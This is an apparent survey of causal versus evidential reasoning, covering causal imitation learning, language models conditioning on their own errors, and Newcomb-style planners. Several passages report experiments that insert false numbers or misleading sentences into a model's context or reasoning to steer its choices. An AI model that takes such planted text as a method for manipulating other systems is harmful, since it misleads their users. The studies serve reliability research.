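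*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the most common case, in which the misleading input is the previous action. It uses only recordings, with no further interaction. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such methods can have strong guarantees, because in their analysis only interaction reliably prevents the problem.

Hiding an agent's past actions from it does not work in a bandit problem, because the agent cannot learn from a reward without knowing which arm produced it. The agent should use its past pulls to interpret the rewards, but must not count the pulls themselves as evidence.

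### When can an imitator match the expert at all?

Even an imitator that handles its own actions correctly may lack information it needs. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drone footage of a motorway that shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the brake lights to which the drivers responded. In their numerical example, the right action depends on both what the drone can see and what it can't. The expert always succeeds, while an imitator that chooses each action exactly as often as the expert does, given what the drone can see, succeeds half the time.

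For a single decision, the causal graph alone provides an exact test of whether an imitator is guaranteed to be able to match the expert. The test removes the arrows that leave the action and checks whether the imitator can see a set of variables that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. If so, the imitator can match the expert by copying the expert's action frequencies given those variables. If there is no such set, the graph alone cannot guarantee a match, although details of the recorded probabilities sometimes can. Cloning passes this test when the imitator sees everything the expert acted on.

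Matching an expert is a different problem from working out what an action does. In one example, the record is enough to determine the effect of every policy, but no policy does as well as the expert. In another, the outcome is missing from the record, so nobody can calculate how well any policy does, but taking each action as often as the expert does overall is guaranteed to match the expert's results.

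Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the test to several decisions. One of their examples amounts to a game with two hidden coins, each showing 0 or 1. The expert's first move copies coin 1. A signal then shows 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ, and the expert's second move copies the signal. The player wins if the two moves differ when coin 2 shows 1, or match when it shows 0. The expert always wins, but an imitator that sees only the signal wins half the time, because the signal carries no information about coin 2 unless coin 1 is also known.

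The graph of this game satisfies Pearl and Robins's sequential back-door condition, which is therefore not enough for imitation. The expert's second move is good only if the first move was informed. Kumor and colleagues therefore check the decisions from last to first, each time assuming that the imitator will make all later moves. This also covers cases where a later move makes an earlier mistake irrelevant. They prove that their test is exact.

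The bandit fails it, because the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time from the first round, while a newcomer pulls it only 20% of the time. But the intervening agent catches up later. Swamy and colleagues show that an interactive learner can match the expert's long-run average if the latent variable stays fixed, observations eventually reveal it, and early mistakes can be repaired. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers latent variables that change during an episode and ones hidden even from the expert. It also bounds the imitator's shortfall in the setting of Vuorio and colleagues, who had not given a bound.

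More recent work applies the graphical tests to longer tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, use simulated robots that walk through mazes. The expert knows which way its body is facing, while the imitator has a compass that the wind disturbs. The test says to ignore the compass, because its link with the expert's turns breaks down when the wind changes. Earlier methods that follow this advice do well only in small mazes, as their success rates relative to the expert's show:

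| Task | Causal cloning | Causal adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 30.8% | 0% |

Cloning drifts off course on long routes. The adversarial method, which rewards the imitator for behaviour that resembles the recordings, rarely reaches the end of a long route and so learns little about it. Tagor and colleagues combine the graphical test with algorithms that learn from both the recordings and the imitator's own attempts. The combined methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that used the compass almost always failed. The mazes were built to make the compass misleading, so the comparison with the earlier causal methods is more informative.

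The new algorithms still need practice in the environment, and someone must give them a correct causal graph. To keep the calculation manageable, they apply the test only to a short window of recent steps, which is valid if influences last a limited time. A latent variable that affects the whole episode, such as which arm of the bandit is best, seems to violate that condition.

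## Do language models treat their own output as evidence?

People who write about a subject usually know things that their text does not show. Someone who writes an article about a research paper, for example, has normally checked who the author is, so a language model trained on such articles learns that the names in them are usually right. Douglas and colleagues consider a model that doesn't know the author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. The model should then become more confident that Maxwell is the author, as if someone who knew had written the name, and continue on that basis.

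Treating its own output as evidence would be self-delusion in a language model, with words as the actions and the writer's knowledge as the latent variable θ. This is hard to test because a model may stick to its mistakes for other reasons.

### A derivation with four words

Ortega and colleagues work through the case with a text of four words. A user types x1, the model produces x2, the user types x3, and the model has to predict x4. If people who knew θ had written the first three words, the posterior would be

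P(θ | x1, x2, x3) ∝ P(θ) × P(x1 | θ) × P(x2 | θ, x1) × P(x3 | θ, x1, x2)

But the model produced x2 without knowing θ, so the correct posterior is

P(θ | x1, do(x2), x3) ∝ P(θ) × P(x1 | θ) × P(x3 | θ, x1, x2)

The model's own word, like the statistician's simulated number, contributes no likelihood term. The last factor still conditions on it, because the user may be replying to it.

Suppose there are ten possible authors, all equally likely as far as the model can tell. Human writers name the right one 91% of the time and each wrong one 1% of the time. The user asks who wrote the paper, the model guesses "Maxwell", and the user replies "Really?", which is three times as likely after a wrong name as after the right one. The probability that Maxwell is the author is then:

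| | After the guess | After the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Guess counted as evidence | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Guess treated as an intervention | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be large when the user's words are ambiguous. They illustrate it with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps saying that cheeseburgers are on the menu, although the customer has corrected it to tacos. The example doesn't fit the theory very well, because even a model that counted every statement as evidence should have answered "tacos". The assistant agrees to "tacos" after each correction, so by the last question its own statements are evenly split between the two and the customer's all favour tacos.

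### Wrong totals in the history

Researchers described in 2023 how a language model's false statements can lead it to make more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on a related effect they call self-conditioning. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds its value to a running total and replies with only the new total.

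The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

A small, constant error rate would also add up over many turns. Sinha and colleagues therefore measured whether each new total followed correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. This accuracy also declined as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone reduces it somewhat. It fell further as they put more errors into the history.

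Larger models were more accurate over long histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history lowered their accuracy too.

Reasoning before answering did remove this effect in the Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The history left out their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Gemma3 models still became less accurate when the history contained worked answers with mistakes. Asking models to recheck the total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context, the amount of text a model can take in. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited,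 and sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking.

A Gemma3 model also stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. The model could do without the earlier turns because the task requires only the latest total. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly leaves out all the assistant's earlier replies from conversations. It gives examples, including some from GPT-5.2, in which errors in earlier replies carried over into later ones when the earlier replies were kept. However, leaving out replies has the same drawback as hiding a bandit player's past pulls. In the four-word example, "Really?" means little without the name it refers to.

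### Inserting text into the record

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a 400-step ledger task that included numbering each record. The model's answers went back into its context. It made no counting errors in 20 runs. In a second experiment, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's answers at around step 100, and the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

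Continuing from the wrong number is not necessarily a delusion. Serval points out that the task asked the model to carry the previous value forward, and several mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. An ideal reasoner could count the records again and would not need its earlier answers, but a model that can do only limited computation per answer may do better to rely on them, as a person relies on notes. The "Maxwell" case is different because the model did not work the name out from anything.

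Serval also found that the counter failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. In a later 200-step test, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone, in 19 when neutral text was added, and in none when the neutral text was replaced with an accurate reminder of the same length. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Serval could test the single reminder in 15 runs, and the count never recovered in five of them and stayed correct to the end in four.

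Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, intervened in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b as it tried to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They stopped its reasoning at various points, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and forced it to choose. When the model had given its final move in the original run a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested move. At 95% or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

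The model was harder to sway when it was more confident. This would be expected if it weighed the sentence as testimony against what it already believed, but copying could also produce this pattern, since a small influence can reverse a close decision. The whole grid was visible, so the model had no hidden fact to infer, although the forced choice gave it no time to check the claim. Okcu and colleagues compared different sentences, but a test of the prediction would compare the same sentence from different sources.

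*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) comes closer to that by presenting the same error either as the model's own output or as coming from an external source. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch, and this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. On one set of maths problems, external errors prompted 179.5% more correction markers, such as "wait" or "but".

This agrees with the prediction, since the models were less critical of their own words than of someone else's. However, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that the models were trained on few examples of writers correcting themselves, and that the word activates an ability they already had. Alternatively, the model may treat "Wait" as evidence that the writer has noticed a mistake. The result is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

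### Rival explanations

The wrong totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment may have been evidence about the writer. They could not have misled the models about a hidden fact, because the dictionary and the requested words were all in the prompt. Suppose 99% of writers are careful and make mistakes 1% of the time, while the other 1% are careless and make mistakes half the time. A model imitating a writer of unknown type should initially assign a probability of 1.5% to an error. That probability should rise to 17% after one error and 48% after two in a row. Because the model's prediction of the next answer is also its answer, predicting more errors leads it to make more.

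Sinha and colleagues suggest something like this in describing a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". This drift has the same form as self-delusion, with the writer's reliability as θ, and it resembles the card game in which a first diamond was evidence of a random player. But its symptoms differ, because a model that has inferred a careless writer should be less confident in "Maxwell", while one that has inferred a knowledgeable writer should be more confident.

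Another possibility is that models repeat what is already in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check the drafts before solving the problem. On a set of competition maths problems, one wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%. In a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, the models' attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not.

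Even when the prompt said outright that the draft was wrong, accuracy usually remained well below the level without a draft. Copying explains this more naturally than treating the draft as evidence, because a reader who knows that a statement is false should stop counting it as evidence for its conclusion. The drafts came from a few strong open models, so the effect does not depend on the model having written them. The result also qualifies the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning, because Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models saw only totals from earlier turns, whereas a draft solution contains an argument the model can follow.

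Length alone explains some of the decline, as the error-free histories showed. Serval reports similar evidence from the ledger, where the model also had to recognise records it had seen before. Among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the rate of recognition errors rose from about 0.1% in the first half to more than 1% in the second. The increase rests on only five late errors on each of the two computers used.

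Correlations in ordinary output are harder to interpret. According to *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), later parts of a long answer are less likely to be correct when more of the earlier parts are wrong, in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. These errors were not inserted experimentally, so the difficulty of the problem may be a confounder, causing both early and late mistakes.

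To test for inference about a latent variable, an experimenter needs a fact that the training writers knew but the model cannot know. One could train a language model on short reports from invented towns, whose writers knew the local weather, and draw the weather afresh for each report. The model would then write the first mention of the weather itself, and the experimenter would record the probabilities it gives to different thermometer readings. If it writes "snow", the explanations predict different results:

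| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Inference about the weather | Low readings become more probable, as if a resident had reported snow, and the shift is larger if the training writers were more reliable |
| Imitation of a careless writer | Planting obvious mistakes in the report leads to more mistakes on unrelated matters |
| Repetition | "Snow" recurs even after the text says that it was wrong |
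| Long context | Neutral text of the same length does as much harm |

An agent that treated its own words as interventions would give the same forecast before and after writing "snow", but would change it if a resident had written the word. The experimenter should therefore also present the sentence as written by a resident, and as chosen by a coin toss. Vuorio and colleagues ran a comparable bandit experiment, but on a small network trained only on bandits. None of the language-model studies above makes all of these comparisons.

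### Training on the model's own output

Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is used to train a later model, the new model will only confirm the old one's delusions. Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model on its own output removes them. Both can be right, depending on what follows the model's words in the data. If the guess "Maxwell" is followed by more of the model's own sentences about Maxwell, the next model learns to continue in the same way. If it is followed by a user's correction or a grader's verdict, the next model can learn how often such guesses are right. In the example with ten authors, about one in ten guesses would be correct, so the network would learn to give its own guess a probability of 0.1.

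The network also has to distinguish its own guesses from the statements of people who know. Ortega and colleagues point out that its training therefore has to cover each word both as an action and as an observation.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that common methods already have this benefit, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They measured the benefit in the small transformer that played the padlock game and leave full-scale language models to future work. Sinha and colleagues' results with reasoning models are consistent with the idea, since reinforcement learning had trained those models on their own attempts. But the models also reasoned before each answer and did not see their earlier reasoning, so it is unclear which of these differences protected them.

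Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B partly on its own output. For each wrong draft, the training text combined a passage in which the model had correctly rejected the draft with a solution it had written without seeing one. After training, its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another. Both post-training accuracies were still below the model's original accuracy without a draft, and it had become worse at using correct drafts. These results measure resistance to bad drafts, many of them written by other models. Testing whether such training reduces self-delusion would require something like the weather experiment, run on the same language model before and after training, which none of these studies does.

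## How do causal and evidential planners differ over many steps?

Savage's rule doesn't specify which forecast to use for each action. Evidential decision theory uses P(o | a), and causal decision theory uses P(o | do(a)). This difference changes the decision in two standard philosophical problems.

### Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both.

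Everitt and colleagues treat the contents of the opaque box as the latent variable θ. It is full or empty with probability 1/2 each, and the predictor is wrong with probability ε. By Bayes' rule, the box is full with probability 1 − ε given that the agent takes one box, and with probability ε given that it takes two. The evidential values are

- one box: (1 − ε) × 1,000,000
- two boxes: 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000

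Taking one box has the higher value whenever ε is below 0.4995, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is enough. Under intervention, the probability of a full box stays at 1/2 whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. A different prior would change both figures but not the $1,000 gap, so the causal rule always takes two boxes.

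The toxoplasmosis problem has the same structure but reverses the intuition many people have about Newcomb's problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone offers the agent a kitten. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Half the population is infected. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy people do so with probability 0.2.

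| | Pet | Don't pet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
| Causal value | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

An evidential planner leaves the kitten alone because petting it would be evidence of infection, while a causal planner pets it because petting does not cause infection.

Everitt and colleagues argue that such problems are common, because they require only that an action be evidence about something it does not cause. For example, employers guess which employees are trustworthy, and someone who can read a program's source code may predict what it will do.

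### Three ways to value a plan

Over several rounds, a planner chooses a policy π, and one can calculate the policy's value backwards from the end. Everitt and colleagues give the agent a fixed lifetime of m rounds and define the value of an action by

V(past, a_t) = Σ_o F(o_t) × (u(o_t) + V(past, a_t, o_t))

where u is utility, F is the planner's forecast of the next observation, and the last term is the value of continuing with π. They require a policy to be time consistent, meaning that its action has the highest value at every history. An agent with such a policy never reaches a point where it would rather do something else. The three planners differ only in F:

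- Action-evidential: P(o_t | past, a_t)
- Policy-evidential: P(o_t | past, a_t, π from round t + 1 to m)
- Causal: P(o_t | past, do(a_t))

The action-evidential planner treats only its next action as evidence. The policy-evidential planner also conditions on its later actions agreeing with π, however the interaction turns out. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

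Everitt and colleagues argue that time consistency usually prevents a policy-evidential planner from making rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Once it was raining, the improbable action would not normally be the best one, so the planner could not include it in its policy.

One might expect a fourth planner that intervenes on its whole policy, but Everitt and colleagues prove in their Proposition 7 that its forecast of the next observation would be the same as the causal planner's. Intervening on the later actions deletes their mechanisms, which leaves

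Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(o_t | θ, past, a_t) × (the mechanisms of later observations)

When the planner intervenes on its actions, the only mechanisms left after o_t are those of the later observations. These sum to 1 over all possible later observations, so the later part of the plan doesn't affect the prediction of o_t. When the planner conditions on its actions instead, the mechanisms of the later actions also remain. They depend on θ and o_t, so a planned action can be evidence about an earlier observation.

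### Whether to see the doctor

Everitt and colleagues use a longer version of the toxoplasmosis problem to show how the two evidential planners can disagree. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. Infected and healthy people are equally likely to go. If the agent stays at home, it always meets a kitten if healthy, but if infected it meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill straight away. An agent that meets a kitten then decides whether to pet it, with the same probabilities and utilities as before.

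Suppose the agent has stayed at home and met a kitten. Not petting it lowers the probability of infection to 1/21, while petting raises it to 4/9. Both evidential planners would therefore leave the kitten alone, and the value at that point is −10/21. They disagree about how likely they are to get that far:

- Action-evidential: staying at home is no evidence about the parasite, so the agent falls ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/5. The value of staying at home is 2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21), or about −4.3.
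- Policy-evidential: planning not to pet the kitten is already evidence of health, so the probability of falling ill at once is only 10/31. The value of staying at home is 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21), or about −3.5.

Going to the doctor has a value of −4, so the action-evidential planner goes and the policy-evidential planner stays at home. The causal planner also goes. Everitt and colleagues leave out the causal planner's calculation, but their model gives a value of −4.4 for staying at home and petting any kitten that appears.

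The disagreement between the evidential planners depends on the probability assigned to an action that has no effect. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still chooses "yes" or "no" as its second action, and Everitt and colleagues' figures give each a probability of 1/2. An infected agent that stays at home then matches the plan's second action, "no", with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, compared with 0.8 for a healthy agent. Conditioning on "no" therefore lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 35%.

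If the idle action were almost certainly "no", the infected agent would match the plan with probability about 0.84. The plan would no longer be evidence of health, staying at home would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential planner would see the doctor as well. Its choice changes at a probability of about 0.62. A modeller who conditions on whole policies therefore has to choose probabilities carefully even for actions that do nothing.

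### Looking into the box and signing a contract

In another variant, the agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Looking is free and does not change the contents. With a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time, Everitt and colleagues calculate these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
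| Look, take two boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take two boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Two further policies, in which the choice depends on what the agent sees, are worth $500,500 to every planner.

Both evidential planners refuse to look in the box. Once the agent knows what is in the box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever it saw. Looking and then taking one box has a high policy-evidential value, but this plan is not time consistent, because the agent would switch to taking both boxes after looking.

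The evidential planners therefore compare leaving the opaque box closed with looking inside and then taking both boxes. The action-evidential planner would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed. The policy-evidential planner would pay up to $979,000, because it treats the plan to take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty. The causal planner takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and has no preference between the two.

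A contract has the opposite effect. For $300,000, the agent can bind itself to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it signs before the prediction, the predictor expects it to take one box and fills the opaque box. Signing and taking one box is then worth $700,000 to all three planners. The evidential planners refuse because they expect $990,000 without a contract, but the causal planner expects only $501,000, so it signs. It would pay up to $499,000 for the contract, while the evidential planners would pay at most $10,000. If the predictor has already made its prediction, signing cannot change what is in the box, so the causal planner refuses too.

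Everitt and colleagues also wrote a program for the three rules, which made the following decisions:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, two boxes |
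| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

### What the causal planner does with its past actions

It is easy to assume that a causal planner never treats its own actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues' causal planner intervenes only on its next action. Written out with the latent variable, its forecast is

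P(o_t | past, do(a_t)) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(o_t | θ, past, a_t)

The past includes the agent's earlier actions, so P(θ | past) conditions on them. The agent therefore treats an action as an intervention while considering it and as evidence after taking it. The Bayesian control rule instead uses P(θ | do(a_1:t), o_1:t), where past actions are also interventions.

In the five-armed bandit, a causal planner of this kind would have the same delusion as the imitator if it started with the imitator's model of an expert. After one unrewarded pull of arm 3, it would assign probability 1/3 to arm 3 being best, whereas the control rule gives 1/13.

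This also affects how the causal planner evaluates a plan, because the value of a later round uses the beliefs the planner will hold by then. Suppose the illness in the toxoplasmosis problem arrives one round after the kitten, and nothing in between is informative. Everitt and colleagues do not work through this case, but their definition settles it:

| Planner | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
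|---|---|---|
| Their causal planner | 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
| Planner that treats past actions as interventions too | 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

Delaying the illness by a round makes their causal planner agree with the evidential ones. Proposition 7 does not rule this out, because it concerns only the forecast of the next observation. None of the examples in the table of decisions shows this effect. In those with two steps, the first action is equally likely under every value of θ, so it gives no evidence about θ once it is in the past.

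The right posterior depends on what produced the past actions. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them infected, have each met a kitten. If they acted on impulse, 400 infected and 100 healthy people petted theirs, so 80% of those who petted a kitten are infected. Somebody who remembers petting a kitten on impulse yesterday should count it as evidence of infection. If they all instead followed a calculation that recommends petting whether or not they are infected, all 1,000 petted the kitten. Half of them are infected, so having petted it is no evidence.

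If the calculation decides nine times in ten and impulse decides the rest, the answer falls in between, with 490 infected and 460 healthy people petting the kitten, so 51.6% of those who pet it are infected. For each value of θ, the likelihood of a past action should always be the probability that the process that actually produced the action would produce it given that value. If that probability is the same for every θ, the action counts as an intervention.

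Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's actions can differ from its plan, because the agent is part of its environment, which may alter its program. The agent's model therefore includes mechanisms for its own actions, P(a_t | θ, past), and gives every action some probability, since the agent could not otherwise condition on it. They acknowledge that this does not match the fixed policy that the planner computes. Conditioning on past petting is right if the parasite caused it, but is self-delusion if the planner has been in control since the first round. A planner that has only just taken over from impulse should condition on the earlier actions and treat its own as interventions, as when an expert shakes a box first and the agent shakes it next.

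Later work uses the word "causal" differently. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the causal rule as updating beliefs only on observations and not on actions, and refer the reader to Everitt and colleagues for details. Their description fits the posterior of the Bayesian control rule better than the definition they refer to. The possibilities are:

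| Planner | Past actions | Next action | Planned later actions, when forecasting the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Evidence | Evidence | Ignored |
| Policy-evidential | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Causal, as Everitt and colleagues define it | Evidence | Intervention | No effect |
| Causal, as Meulemans and colleagues describe it | Intervention | Intervention | No effect |

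Meulemans and colleagues adopt the action-evidential rule, partly because current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", each combining a policy for the agent with an environment. It updates these beliefs on its actions as well as its observations.

They also give a condition under which this is safe. If the agent's prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent as it really is, its predictions almost surely converge to the truth. The bandit imitator fails this condition because every hypothesis it considers describes an expert who already knows the best arm, which the imitator does not. The condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes which universe is the actual one. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee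 covers only the actions the agent takes, so its predictions about other actions may stay wrong.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what can happen without the condition. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a mixture of all computable environments and learns only from its observations. Their variant, joint AIXI, predicts both actions and observations with one mixture, which makes it a kind of action-evidential planner. They consider an environment that returns the agent's last action as the observation. Some action sequences prevent the joint mixture from ever settling on this rule, although AIXI's own mixture can learn it.

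The result is a worst case. No computer program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to one also solves the problem for every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that rescaling does not work for random environments, but the question is open.

### Where the modeller puts the uncertainty

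The evidential planners need only the probabilities of actions and observations given the past. The causal planner also needs to know which uncertainty is about θ and which comes from the environment's random response. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can always sum θ out and replace it with a single latent state that has probability 1. The probabilities of all actions and observations stay the same, so neither evidential planner changes its decisions. But the causal planner becomes identical to the action-evidential one, because the latent state is now certain and actions can't provide evidence about it.

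The new model of the toxoplasmosis problem omits the parasite and has a mechanism by which people fall ill with probability 0.8 if they pet a kitten and 0.2 if they don't. Intervening leaves this mechanism in place, so the causal planner now values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, and doesn't pet the kitten. The same mistake gave a newcomer to the prize-or-frog game a 90% chance of the prize, but here the person who writes the model makes it.

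The policy-evidential planner can still disagree with the other two planners in a model with a single latent state. In the version with the doctor, planning not to pet a kitten raises the probability of meeting one from 3/5 to 21/31, even when θ is removed.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the modeller has to decide where to put the uncertainty, and that finding a general principle for doing so is an open problem. In the kitten example, the modeller could use an experiment to choose between the models. If people assigned by coin toss to pet kittens fell ill no more often than others, the model without the parasite would be wrong about the mechanism, even though it fits all the observational data. In Newcomb's problem, a coin toss would also replace the decision process that the predictor was trying to predict, so it is less clear that the experiment would answer the original question.

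### Reading causal beliefs off preferences

The modeller could instead try to find out what causal model a decision-maker already uses. Savage showed that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility, with probabilities and utilities that one can work out from their choices. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove a result of this kind, which economists call a representation theorem, for causal beliefs.

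In their theorem, the options are interventions and conditional instructions such as "if it is raining, do(a), otherwise do(b)". The central idea is that indifference between options can reveal a causal belief. For example, a healthy person who believes that petting a kitten cannot infect them should be indifferent between "pet the kitten" and "pet the kitten and stay free of the parasite", because the addition changes nothing. If they believe it might infect them, they should prefer the second option.

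Halpern and Piermont need five axioms:

- Cancellation: if two lists of options prescribe the same interventions in every situation, only distributed differently over the entries, the person cannot prefer every entry in one list to the matching entry in the other.
- Model uniqueness: the person is unsure only about background conditions, not about how the variables influence each other.
- Definiteness: after any intervention, every other variable has some value.
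- Centeredness: setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: causal influence never runs in a circle.

They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a causal model, a probability distribution over background conditions and a utility function together reproduce them. The causal model is unique, except in situations to which the person gives no weight, only if a stronger form of definiteness holds. This stronger condition fails if the person does not care about some variable. For example, if someone does not care what a barometer shows, their choices will never reveal whether they think the weather controls it.

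The theorem cannot settle whether an agent should be a causal or an evidential planner, because it assumes that the options are interventions. It also covers only single decisions. Halpern and Piermont leave sequences for future work, but they expect the order of simple interventions not to matter in a causal model. Somebody who prefers "do(y) and do(z)" to "do(y) and do(z')" should still prefer do(z) to do(z') after do(y). This need not hold in the older philosophical account of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, where an intervention moves to the most similar possible world in which the chosen event happens. Each move can change which worlds count as most similar, so the order can affect the result.

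Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study repeated decisions in *Unintended Consequences*, without proving a new representation theorem. Their agent is unsure which causal model is true. In each round it intervenes, observes some of the results and updates its beliefs. They call a situation a steady state if the best action, given the agent's beliefs, produces only evidence that leaves those beliefs unchanged.

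A false belief can survive in a steady state even if the agent treats all its actions as interventions. In one example, an invented tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each day as they predict, and because they never skip the ritual, they never learn that it would have risen anyway. The tribe does not treat its decision to perform the ritual as evidence about anything, so this is not self-delusion.

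The other main example is a colonial governor who offers a reward for dead cobras. He expects the cobra population to fall, but people start breeding cobras for the money, and some of the cobras escape. This result is impossible under his model, so he has to abandon the model, and he withdraws the reward. An agent can more easily correct a false belief about an action it takes than one about an action it avoids.

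Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if the environment is deterministic and the agent considers the true model possible from the start. If the environment is random and the agent doesn't consider the true model possible, it may never settle. In their example, two actions each succeed half the time, but the agent considers only two models. In one, the first action succeeds 75% of the time and the second 50%, and in the other these figures are reversed. When the agent keeps choosing the first action, it succeeds half the time, which fits the model in which the second action is better. It therefore switches to the second action, and the results then favour the first in the same way. The agent goes back and forth forever, even though it updates correctly on every result and never counts its own choices as evidence.

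## Is an agent ever right to treat its own choice as evidence?

Whether a past action is evidence about a latent variable depends on the process that produced the action. An action the agent is still choosing is harder to classify, because that process is the agent's own unfinished deliberation. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent can learn anything from such a choice.

### Probabilities for one's own options

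The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that, for the person choosing, a present choice is irrelevant to any past event. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi later defended the related claim that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are deliberating about. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Someone who is certain not to open box 2 no longer has a choice between the boxes.

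One argument for this view is that betting prices don't measure a person's beliefs about their own choices. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the price they would pay for a bet on it. Suppose someone thinks they are 60% likely to open box 1, and a ticket pays $10 if they do. By this measure the ticket should be worth $6 to them, but once they hold it they can make it pay $10 by opening box 1.

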